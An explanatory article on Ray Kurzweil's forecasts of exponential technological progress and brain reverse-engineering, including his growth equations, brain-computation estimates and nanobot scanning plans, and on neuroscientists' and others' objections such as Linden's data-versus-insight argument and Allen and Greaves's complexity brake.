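# Scientific objections to exponential technological progress and to reverse-engineering the human brain

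## The forecasts in dispute and the terms they use

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor first known for machines that read text and recognise speech, has been forecasting the course of technology since the 1980s. His central claim is that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and derives dates from it. He predicts that computers will match the raw processing power of a human brain, that scientists will understand how the brain functions well enough to build machines on the same principles, and that by 2029 a machine will converse in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He expects the singularity around 2045, by which he means a period of change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life.

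Neuroscientists, physicists, biologists and computer scientists have objected to these forecasts since the mid-2000s. Some doubt that any technological trend can keep accelerating for so long. Others mostly accept the trend in computing but deny that understanding of the brain is advancing as quickly. Both groups use a little mathematics and some basic anatomy in their arguments, as well as the phrase "reverse-engineering the brain", which covers several different projects.

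### Exponential growth and its look-alikes

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal period of time, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. If an exponentially growing quantity starts at N₀ and takes time T to double (its doubling time), it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday. After seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it.

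On an ordinary graph such a curve looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical, which makes it hard to read. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding to it. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale, because the logarithm of the formula above is log₂N₀ + t/T, which has a constant slope of 1/T. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If the line bends downward, the percentage growth rate is falling, even if the quantity still rises every year.

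The same arithmetic gives a doubling time from two measurements. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is about thirteen and a half doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he states.

In double exponential growth, the rate of exponential growth also rises exponentially. Suppose a quantity doubles once in its first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. After forty years it has doubled fifteen times and grown 32,768-fold, compared with 16-fold at a steady one doubling per decade. On a logarithmic scale, double exponential growth curves upward, while plain exponential growth is a straight line. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, said he found double exponential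 growth when he plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by speed per $1,000. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year at the time of writing. He describes the 2024 graph, which starts in 1939, as a roughly straight line, so it shows plain exponential growth.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and beside it an S-curve that begins in almost the same way but has a ceiling of 100:

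| Year | Exponential growth | Its logarithm (base 2) | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 91.2 |

In year 2 the two differ by about 3 percent, less than the error in many real measurements. By year 10 the exponential is eleven times as high. Someone who has only the early figures cannot easily tell which curve they belong to. (The lily pads are on an S-curve too, since they have to stop when they run out of lake.)

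Kurzweil uses the word paradigm for one technical approach, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits. He wrote in 2001 that each paradigm follows an S-curve until engineers exhaust it and another takes over. He counted Moore's law as the fifth such paradigm in computing. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that chipmakers fit twice as many transistors on an integrated circuit about every two years. Kurzweil expects computing speed per dollar to keep growing, whatever the machines are made of.

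### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a nerve cell, which receives and sends electrical signals. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

Kurzweil assumed that the human brain has 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections in total. Ganapati put the cerebral cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer, at about 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses, more than twice the connections Kurzweil assumed for the whole brain. Those figures appear in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, a report for the magazine Wired on a talk Kurzweil gave in August 2010. The safest estimate for the whole brain is roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.

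Kurzweil used his count to derive the unit in which he states many of his forecasts. He assumed that each connection performs about 200 calculations per second, so one brain performs 10¹¹ × 10³ × 200, or 2 × 10¹⁶, calculations per second. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's work on brain simulation, gave Ganapati a comparable figure. He said a computer would need to perform at least 3.68 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and have 3.2 million billion bytes of memory, to simulate a human brain.

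An error in this unit changes the forecast dates relatively little. If the true figure is ten times higher, computers need about 3.3 more doublings, which take a little over three years if speed per dollar doubles annually. Kurzweil made this point himself. He also granted that processing power is only a precondition, because a machine as fast as a brain still needs what he called the software of intelligence.

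### Three aims under one name

Engineers reverse-engineer a device by taking it apart to learn how it works and then building something that works by the same principles. People who talk about reverse-engineering the brain may have any of three aims in mind, and a scientist could achieve one without the others.

One aim is to understand the brain's principles of operation, meaning what its regions compute and by what steps. In 2001 Kurzweil gave the example of the engineer Lloyd Watts, whose software model of the auditory system located and identified sounds by following the processing stages biologists had found in the ear and brain. This kind of work does not require a record of every connection in a person's brain, because much of the wiring within a region is repetitive.

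Whole-brain emulation aims to build a computer model from the measured structure of one particular brain that reproduces that brain's activity, including its memories. Kurzweil called this downloading and distinguished it from scanning a brain in order to understand it. The makers of an emulation would have to record the position of every neuron, its connections and the concentrations of its neurotransmitters. They would also have to know how neurons and small groups of neurons behave, but Kurzweil thought they would not need to know how all of the higher-level processes work. If he is right, an emulation could run without its makers knowing how it thinks.

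The remaining aim is a machine as capable as a brain, whether or not it works like one. The usual yardstick is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Turing left the details open, and Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than those of other versions. The test does not require the machine's builders to know neuroscience, but whether they need it in practice is one of the points in dispute.

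Statements about reverse-engineering the brain often shift between these aims. Ganapati opened with reverse-engineering the brain so that scientists could simulate it, then moved directly to machines more powerful than the brain. Later in the article, Kurzweil says that the real objective is to understand how the brain works, and that a grand simulation is not necessarily the goal. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, argued that people who understand brains should be able to build devices with cognitive abilities, just as physicists who understood nature could build aeroplanes and radios. He noted that the US National Academy of Engineering had made reverse-engineering the brain one of its grand challenges in 2008. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long it would be before anyone could build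 a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029", which is also his date for the Turing test. IEEE Spectrum's critical article *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also summarised his forecast as a brain already reverse-engineered by 2029. Kurzweil's date therefore covers two achievements, and a machine could pass the Turing test that year while the brain remained largely unexplained.

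### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil has restated his forecasts many times, and the statements overlap. The columns give the year he made each one, whether in his 2001 essay, his 2005 book, his August 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit, or his 2024 book.

| Event | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law ends | no later than 2019 | – | – | – |
| A supercomputer matches one brain's processing power | by 2010 | by about 2010 | – | – |
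| A personal computer, or $1,000 of computing, matches it | around 2020 or 2023 | by about 2020 | – | – |
| Complete maps of a human brain's neurons and synapses become possible | 2020s | – | – | – |
| Brain-scanning nanobots become viable | by 2030 | – | – | – |
| Scientists understand all brain regions in detail, or reverse-engineer the brain | – | by about 2025 | about 2030 | – |
| Effective software models of human intelligence exist | – | mid-2020s | – | – |
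| A machine passes the Turing test | – | by the end of the 2020s | – | by 2029 |
| People connect the neocortex to the cloud | – | – | – | 2030s |
| The singularity | – | around 2045 | – | around 2045 |

The nanobots are robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record each neuron from close by. The neocortex is the part of the cortex that handles perception, language and planning, and connecting it to the cloud would mean using remote computers to extend a person's thinking. The two dates for $1,000 of computing come from the 2001 essay, where Kurzweil wrote "around the year 2023" in one list and about 2020 for personal computers in another passage.

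In the same 2001 list, Kurzweil predicted that a brain's worth of computing would cost one cent around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the processing power of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049. Going from one brain to ten billion at the same price takes about thirty-three doublings. He allowed twenty-six years for them, or one doubling every nine or ten months, which is faster than the yearly doubling he reported for his own time. The later dates therefore depend on double exponential growth and would be later still under plain exponential growth.

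The Turing-test date has moved least. Kurzweil traces it to his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and still held to it in 2024. The date for understanding the brain is less settled, partly because press reports gave different dates. In the version of Ganapati's article on the website Gizmodo, reverse-engineering the brain was "only a decade away" and likely by 2020. A later copy, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), is almost identical but gives two decades and 2030. The change came quickly. The science writer John Rennie (2010) quoted the two-decade wording in *How to Build a Brain Wrong* on 17 August, days after the talk. Kurzweil said he had forecast two decades, and 2030 is the fair date to hold him to. That is about five years later than the date in his 2005 book, where he expected a detailed understanding of every brain region "within two decades".

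### Who objected, and when

The first scientific objections concerned the trends. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, published a count of innovations relative to population and concluded that the rate was falling. In 2006 Theodore Modis, also a physicist, argued that growth which looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil had plotted Modis's own milestones as evidence of acceleration, a set of 28 that Modis had distilled from many lists of events in the history of the universe, life and humanity.

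From 2008 the argument shifted towards the brain. The science journalist John Horgan wrote that year that neuroscientists still did not know how the brain encodes information. In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked the one-decade forecast as the press had first reported it, though his main target was Kurzweil's attempt to estimate the brain's complexity from the size of the genome. Kurzweil replied, and Myers responded. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2011 that data about the brain were growing much faster than understanding of it. That autumn Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that science faces a "complexity brake", in which the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the slower they advance. Kurzweil also replied to Allen and Greaves.

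Most earlier critics thought Kurzweil's dates were far too early. In 2013 Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University who connects brains to machines, went further and said that no computer would ever reproduce the human brain.

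## The case for accelerating returns and for copying the brain's design

Kurzweil's argument, which these critics attacked, rests on two claims. The first is that accelerating returns will make brain-level computing power affordable by a date he can calculate. The second is that the brain is a working example of intelligence, which engineers can open up and copy. He needs the second claim because fast hardware can't do anything intelligent without the software.

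### Tools that make better tools

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He wrote in 2001 that in both, each stage uses methods that the previous stage produced. DNA gave early life a way to record what had worked, and engineers now design chips with software that runs on earlier chips. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself goes up.

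Kurzweil's broadest evidence is that major developments have taken less and less time. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and Homo sapiens hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide Web took a few. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. His figure follows if each decade is counted at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Treating the growth as continuous gives about 14,800. This difference matters much less than the difficulty of defining a year of progress.

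Kurzweil does not derive his forecast dates from the milestones. His milestone chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, and when the journalist Kevin Drum extended it into the future, Kurzweil (2006) called this "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and must also check that technologies exist to sustain the trend and will not saturate. By that rule, the milestones are evidence only of past acceleration, and the forecasts have to rest on trends such as the price of computing.

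Critics often object that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does when rabbits reach a new continent and eat the available food. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated tools and on the variety of its surroundings, both of which he considers nearly unlimited. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but his models put that limit beyond this century.

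### Five paradigms and a sixth

Kurzweil's history of computing begins with the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Next came machines built from relays, which are electrically operated switches, and then vacuum-tube computers, such as the one the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952. The fourth paradigm was computers made of separate transistors, which engineers used in the first space launches, and the fifth is integrated circuits.

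In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil explained why one paradigm gives way to another. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum inside. Transistors, a different kind of device, then replaced them. As the limits of an approach become apparent, he argued, the pressure to find a replacement grows. The next approach begins to improve rapidly as the old one levels off, so speed per dollar keeps rising.

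Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit in the 2010s, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. The sixth paradigm would be computing in three dimensions, modelled on the brain. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 interview, he said that the brain's signalling is ten million times slower than electronics but that a hundred trillion connections work at once. His candidates included stacked silicon, carbon nanotube circuits, optical computing and quantum computing. By naming them, he met his own requirement that a forecaster identify what will sustain the trend, though none was yet in commercial use as a general replacement for the flat chip.

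A long record of computing prices supports the argument. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a 2024 summary of his latest book, Kurzweil says that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and now buys about half a trillion. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months, through a world war and several changes of hardware. On the radio programme Science Friday he gave the recent figure as 135 billion, which would make it 54 doublings. The record of one paradigm replacing another is much shorter, since five paradigms give only four transitions, and Modis disputes the inference that a series of S-curves adds up to endless exponential growth.

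### The equations

Kurzweil turned the feedback argument into a small mathematical model. V is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount of knowledge. V grows at the same percentage rate.

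This model produces a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil thought in 2001 that his 49 machines lay on a line that curved upward, so he added N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumed that it also grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times computing power. With k for the product of the constants, and N = N₀e^(gt), where g is the growth rate of spending:

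dW/dt = kNW

Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge:

(1/W) × dW/dt = kN₀e^(gt)

The growth rate itself now rises exponentially. Adding it up from time zero gives the logarithm of W/W₀, and therefore

W = W₀ × exp[(kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where exp[x] is another way to write eˣ. One exponential sits inside another, which makes this a double exponential. If spending doubles every decade, so does the number of times W doubles per decade.

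In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil gave a different solution, V = A × (B^(Ct))^(Dt), where A, B, C and D are constants, and wrongly called it a double exponential. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to A × B^(CDt²). With t² in the exponent, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same factor. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a solution of the right form. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) later complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only the essay and ignored the arguments in the book, which is the better source for the mathematics, at least.

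The slip does not affect the curve he fitted to the data, which is a true double exponential. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's forecasts from 2001 use a curve that rises from 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000 and about 10¹⁶ in 2023. Its doubling time falls from roughly four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

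### What the equations assume

The model treats k as a constant. Every calculation adds the same amount to knowledge, however much people already know, and every addition to knowledge raises computing power by the same amount, so a dollar of computing always buys the same percentage gain in knowledge. Both the exponential growth in the simple model and the double exponential growth in the fuller one depend on this.

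Kurzweil considers the assumption conservative because innovations often multiply one another's effects. A better type of circuit, more efficient wiring and a processor that overlaps its instructions may each double a computer's speed, and together they make it eight times as fast. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1999) had tried out the stronger assumption that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. He found that a fixed number of people working at a steady pace would then produce exponential growth without help from computers. If computers also did the research, computing power would become infinite at a finite date. But he thought the assumption too optimistic, since much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or weakens its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computation.

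Moravec's result for unaided people weakens the evidence from the price record. Kurzweil's simple model predicts a straight line on a logarithmic chart with feedback, but Moravec obtained the same line without feedback. Decades of steadily falling prices therefore cannot show, on their own, that better computers caused the next improvement.

Suppose more generally that knowledge grows in proportion to Wᵃ, where a = 1 is Kurzweil's case. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a sequel to Moravec's note, points out that if a is even slightly above 1, W reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects such solutions because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. If a is below 1, returns diminish. With a = ½ and constant spending, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time. If spending grows exponentially, knowledge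 eventually does too, at twice the rate of spending. For any a below 1, the double exponential disappears, and growth stays exponential only as long as spending keeps growing exponentially.

Kurzweil's own numbers point towards diminishing returns. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the reasoning of his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In its account, Kurzweil put spending on computation at more than $10¹¹ a year and expected it to reach $10¹² by 2030, a rise of up to tenfold. If k were constant, so that each dollar kept buying the same percentage gain in computing power, the growth rate would rise by the same factor. On his fitted curve it rises by only about 36 percent between 2005 and 2030. The curve and the model can both be right only if a dollar buys a much smaller percentage gain in 2030 than in 2005.

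Evidence from outside chip design is harder to interpret. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, tracks chess programs from the 1980s onward by Elo rating, a scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, so each doubling of computing power came with roughly the same gain in points. The returns look sharply diminishing in Elo points, but the programs improved exponentially in their odds of winning, because Elo is a kind of logarithmic scale on which a fixed number of points multiplies those odds by a fixed factor. Choosing a measure is even harder for Kurzweil's W, because there is no agreed unit for knowledge of how to build computers.

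### A brain's worth of computing

Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing speed to predict, from the trend in the price of computing, when computers will match it. His 2001 estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second is based on the number of connections between neurons, because he holds that most of the brain's computing takes place in these connections. He called the estimate conservatively high.

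In the 2005 book he estimated the computation needed for the whole brain from working re-creations of particular regions. Four such estimates fell between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the highest. He estimated that reproducing the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹, assuming 100 events per second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per event. By 2024 he had lowered his working figure to 10¹⁴. The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount on the curve he fitted in 2001.

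| Calculations per second | What the figure stands for | Year on the 2001 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Lowest functional estimate, and his figure in 2024 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁶ | Highest functional estimate, which he used in 2005 | 2023 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | His count of connections in 2001 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁹ | Detailed simulation of every neuron and connection | 2031 |

The largest estimate is 100,000 times the smallest, yet the dates lie within fifteen years of each other. Even at the slower, sixteen-month doubling time of the 2024 book, a tenfold increase in the estimate delays the date by only about four and a half years. This tolerance of error is a strength of his method, but it depends entirely on the growth curve. If the doubling time lengthened to five years, a tenfold increase would add nearly seventeen years, and if growth levelled off below the target, computers would never reach it.

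Kurzweil's dates also depend on a less obvious assumption. From 2000 onward he counted the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that this factor changes the dates by about six years.

Kurzweil derives the date of the singularity from the same kind of arithmetic. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Annual spending of $10¹² on hardware then adds at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new hardware has a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts found no reason why the transformation should come at a billion-fold excess rather than at parity in the 2030s.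 It also noted that he compares one year's production of machines with the entire existing stock of brains, but considered this a minor gap.

### Scanning the brain

Kurzweil regards the brain as the best available source for the software of intelligence. In his Edge reply to Lanier, he expected the hardware by 2020 and the software, the harder task, around 2030.

The most direct scanning method destroys the brain. Technicians freeze it, cut it into extremely thin slices and record the neurons, connections and neurotransmitter concentrations in each slice. In 2001 Kurzweil pointed to a publicly downloadable ten-billion-byte scan of an executed murderer's brain and body, though he granted that its resolution was too low for his purpose. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University planned to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, which Kurzweil thought was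 close to what reverse-engineering required. The remaining problem was speed, for which he cited the Human Genome Project as a precedent. When that project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speeds then possible, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

Scanners outside the skull, such as magnetic resonance imaging, leave the brain intact. Some could already pick out individual cell bodies under certain conditions, and Kurzweil expected later models to resolve the connections and the interiors of synapses. He still thought nanobots in the capillaries were more practical, because existing sensors could record fine detail at close range, although they were still too large and expensive. The nanobots would send their readings over a wireless network to computers that assembled the map. Kurzweil estimated that technology was shrinking by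 a factor of 5.6 in length per decade. At that rate, a device one millimetre across in 2001 would be about seven micrometres across by 2030, roughly the width of a red blood cell. This calculation doesn't address whether anyone could power billions of such machines or steer them through a living brain without harm.

### From scans to working models

Kurzweil describes the brain as a collection of several hundred specialised regions, which researchers can model one at a time. His main example is Lloyd Watts's auditory model, which follows five parallel pathways from the ear and assigns a function to each type of cell or group of cells. Octopus cells, for instance, detect sudden sounds, and a structure called the medial superior olive compares a sound's arrival times at the two ears to locate its source. The software reproduces the signals at each intermediate stage as well as the final result,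 so biologists can check each stage against the brain.

Kurzweil said that by 2001 researchers had detailed mathematical models of several dozen brain regions. He also cited an experiment at the Institute for Nonlinear Science in San Diego, where researchers connected electronic neurons to living neurons from spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled from irregular activity into a stable pattern, as the all-biological network did. This is good evidence that the electronic neurons captured what mattered in that circuit, but much weaker evidence about the human cortex, where researchers have no comparably simple circuit to test against.

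According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his 2005 book, Kurzweil based his two-decade forecast for understanding every brain region on three claims: the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, the size of brain databases was also doubling every year, and working models follow soon after the data. The first two can be measured, at least in principle, but they give a date for understanding the brain only if the third is true.

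Once engineers understand how a brain region works, Kurzweil expects them to improve its methods and run them on circuits millions of times faster than neurons. They could also copy what one machine has learned to others. His speech-recognition team spent years training one computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech, after which any other computer could load the result in seconds. He therefore thinks machines will surpass human intelligence soon after they match it.

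### Why the principles might be simpler than the tissue

Kurzweil estimates that a full record of one brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. He thinks the brain's design is about a billion times simpler, because the wiring within each region is repetitive and because the brain grows from a genome he considers far too small to list its connections, so it must organise itself. The wiring starts out quite random and takes shape as the person learns. Much of the detail in an adult brain therefore comes from that person's experience, and a machine with the same initial design could acquire its own detail by learning.

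He also argues that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive, and that engineers don't need to copy it in a machine. They can replace a cluster of neurons with an algorithm that does the same job. Kurzweil reports, citing Moravec and others, that efficient simulations need only about a thousandth of the theoretical computing capacity of the neurons they replace.

Watts's model is a favourable case for such savings because biologists already knew a lot about what the early auditory system does with sound. He could therefore tell which details to keep and whether the software worked. An engineer who wants to replace the tissue behind planning or language must first find out what that tissue computes. Repetition in the tissue would shorten the description of that computation but would not necessarily speed up its discovery.

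## Neuroscientists' objection that more data has not meant more understanding

Kurzweil's predicted date for understanding the brain depends on working models appearing soon after the data. His critics in and around neuroscience doubt that they will, but differ widely in how much of the rest of his argument they accept. Linden accepts most of Kurzweil's premises but disputes the timetable, while Nicolelis denies that any computer could ever do what a brain does.

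### Exponential data, linear insight

Linden, in *The Singularity is Far*, agrees that processors, microscopes, brain scanners and DNA sequencers have improved exponentially and could reasonably continue to. He also agrees that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system, and he expects science to solve the brain's long-standing mysteries eventually. He disagrees with Kurzweil only on the assumption that exponentially growing records of the brain's connections and activity must bring exponentially growing understanding. Linden thinks this assumption confuses collecting biological data with gaining biological insight. Linden, who had studied the cellular basis of memory for 28 years, thinks insight grows linearly.

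Linden's main example is the human genome. Sequencing it taught biologists that gene duplication is more common than they had thought, and that humans have fewer genes than expected, with more complicated regulation. He calls this useful but far from revelatory, because nobody could look at the finished sequence and see what makes humans unique or how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. He ranks it below the discovery that cells can silence a gene by attaching chemical groups to its DNA (methylation). He says that this and most other insights he considers fundamental came slowly, from small-scale science.

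Linden's example from neuroscience is the Allen Brain Atlas, a free online map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers use it constantly, but he says it has produced few "Eureka!" moments.

Horgan made a similar complaint about medicine. His *Scientific American* column "Singularity Schtick" quotes a report that the genome project had not produced a new range of drugs and might even have slowed drug companies for a time by overloading them with information.

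Both men wrote within about a decade of the finished genome, and the example has since become less one-sided. In 2007 and 2008 geneticists who compared many people's genomes found that variants of a gene called BCL11A affect how much fetal haemoglobin an adult produces. Laboratory work then showed that the gene switches off fetal haemoglobin after birth, and in 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits this switch. The case fits Linden's account of how biologists reach an insight, since it took slower experiments to explain the clue found in the large data set. But it also shows that a data set's yield can look poor for years before it improves.

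### A seven-micrometre robot in crowded tissue

Linden's optimism about instruments does not extend to Kurzweil's nanobots. Kurzweil had told GOOD magazine that by the late 2020s nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries and create virtual reality by replacing the signals from a person's senses. Linden assumes that the device is seven micrometres across, about half the diameter of a typical neuron's cell body, and that it has to manoeuvre through brain tissue. He compares this to moving a Volkswagen Beetle through a multi-storey block of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables filling the gaps.

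The comparison is roughly to scale. If a four-metre Beetle stands for seven micrometres, half an inch stands for about 22 nanometres. Preparing tissue for electron microscopy shrinks the gaps somewhat, but even in living tissue they are only tens of nanometres wide. The device would be at least a hundred times too wide. It would also need a power source and have to escape microglia, the immune cells that engulf foreign bodies in the brain, without disturbing the activity it was measuring.

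Linden's claim that glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, outnumber neurons ten to one is out of date. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved human brains into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted them. They found about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, a ratio of about one to one. Other cells outnumber neurons almost four to one in the cortex and the white matter beneath it, but neurons are the majority in the cerebellum. The correction doesn't make it easier for a nanobot to move between cells, since the gaps are equally narrow whichever cells lie on either side.

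Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid crashing through brain tissue because they would take their readings from inside the capillaries. Most neurons lie within about 20 micrometres of a capillary, and red blood cells as wide as the proposed device already squeeze through. But if the cortex has 220 trillion synapses in about half a litre of tissue, a sphere with a radius of 20 micrometres contains some 15,000 of them, and the device would have to separate their signals through the capillary wall. A rigid device as wide as a red blood cell might also block the flow of blood.

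Experimental devices have begun to solve parts of the problem. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached light-powered electronics smaller than a cell to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and injected them into the veins of mice. The monocytes carried the electronics to an inflamed area of the brain, where the devices stimulated neurons with a precision of about 30 micrometres. Immune cells can pass through vessel walls, so this partly answers Linden. However, Kurzweil's scanning plan needs devices that record neurons, and these stimulate them. The same year, a team led from Cornell University reported a wireless recording implant that worked in mice for about a year. It was about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, roughly ten times too wide for a capillary, and the researchers had to place it surgically.

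By 2013 Kurzweil was telling O'Keefe to expect blood-cell-sized devices in the bloodstream in the 2030s, later than the date he had given GOOD. Linden's doubts about the 2020s look justified. Linden claimed that the problems were enormous and the time short, not that the engineering was impossible.

### The complexity brake

Allen founded a brain-research institute in Seattle in 2003 and through it paid for the atlas that Linden cites. He and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Their argument is broader than Linden's because it covers artificial intelligence as well as the brain.

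Allen and Greaves start from Kurzweil's concession that fast hardware needs software. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the software for human-level intelligence could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They argue that none of these is likely to succeed by 2045.

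They say scientists still understand little about human cognition, so Kurzweil's schedule requires a massive acceleration in understanding, and they see no sign of one. Their examples of real advances include the discovery of long-term potentiation (a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after heavy use) and the discovery that the cortex is organised in columns of cells. Such findings arrive irregularly, and some force researchers to rethink what they thought was settled.

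They expect progress to stay slow because of the complexity brake. *Existential risk from AI*, a web page of extracts and argument maps, reproduces a passage in which they say scientists need ever more complicated theories as well as more specialised knowledge. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they add that closer study of the brain has revealed more variation among neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more. But they expect this to end one day, because the brain is a finite physical object.

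Allen and Greaves thought that duplicating a brain would not avoid the difficulty. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also need to know how everything works together. They thought AI research was far from building intelligence from scratch and was subject to the same brake. They concluded that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. Whether AI depends on a prior understanding of cognition is a separate question, and later AI systems provide evidence on it that Allen and Greaves did not have.

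In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. He is right that people can simulate a system without knowing how the whole produces its behaviour. A programmer can simulate a crowd leaving a stadium from a few rules about how individuals walk, without a theory of crowds. But the programmer has to get those rules right. Kurzweil himself says that a brain emulation requires equivalent rules for neurons, and Allen and Greaves deny that scientists have them.

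Kurzweil responds to the complexity brake by arguing that a useful model can leave out most of the detail. An engineer can model a pancreas, for instance, without modelling every organelle in every cell. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity at one level must carry over to the next. The artificial pancreas that some people with diabetes wear consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program, and its designers didn't have to simulate any cells.

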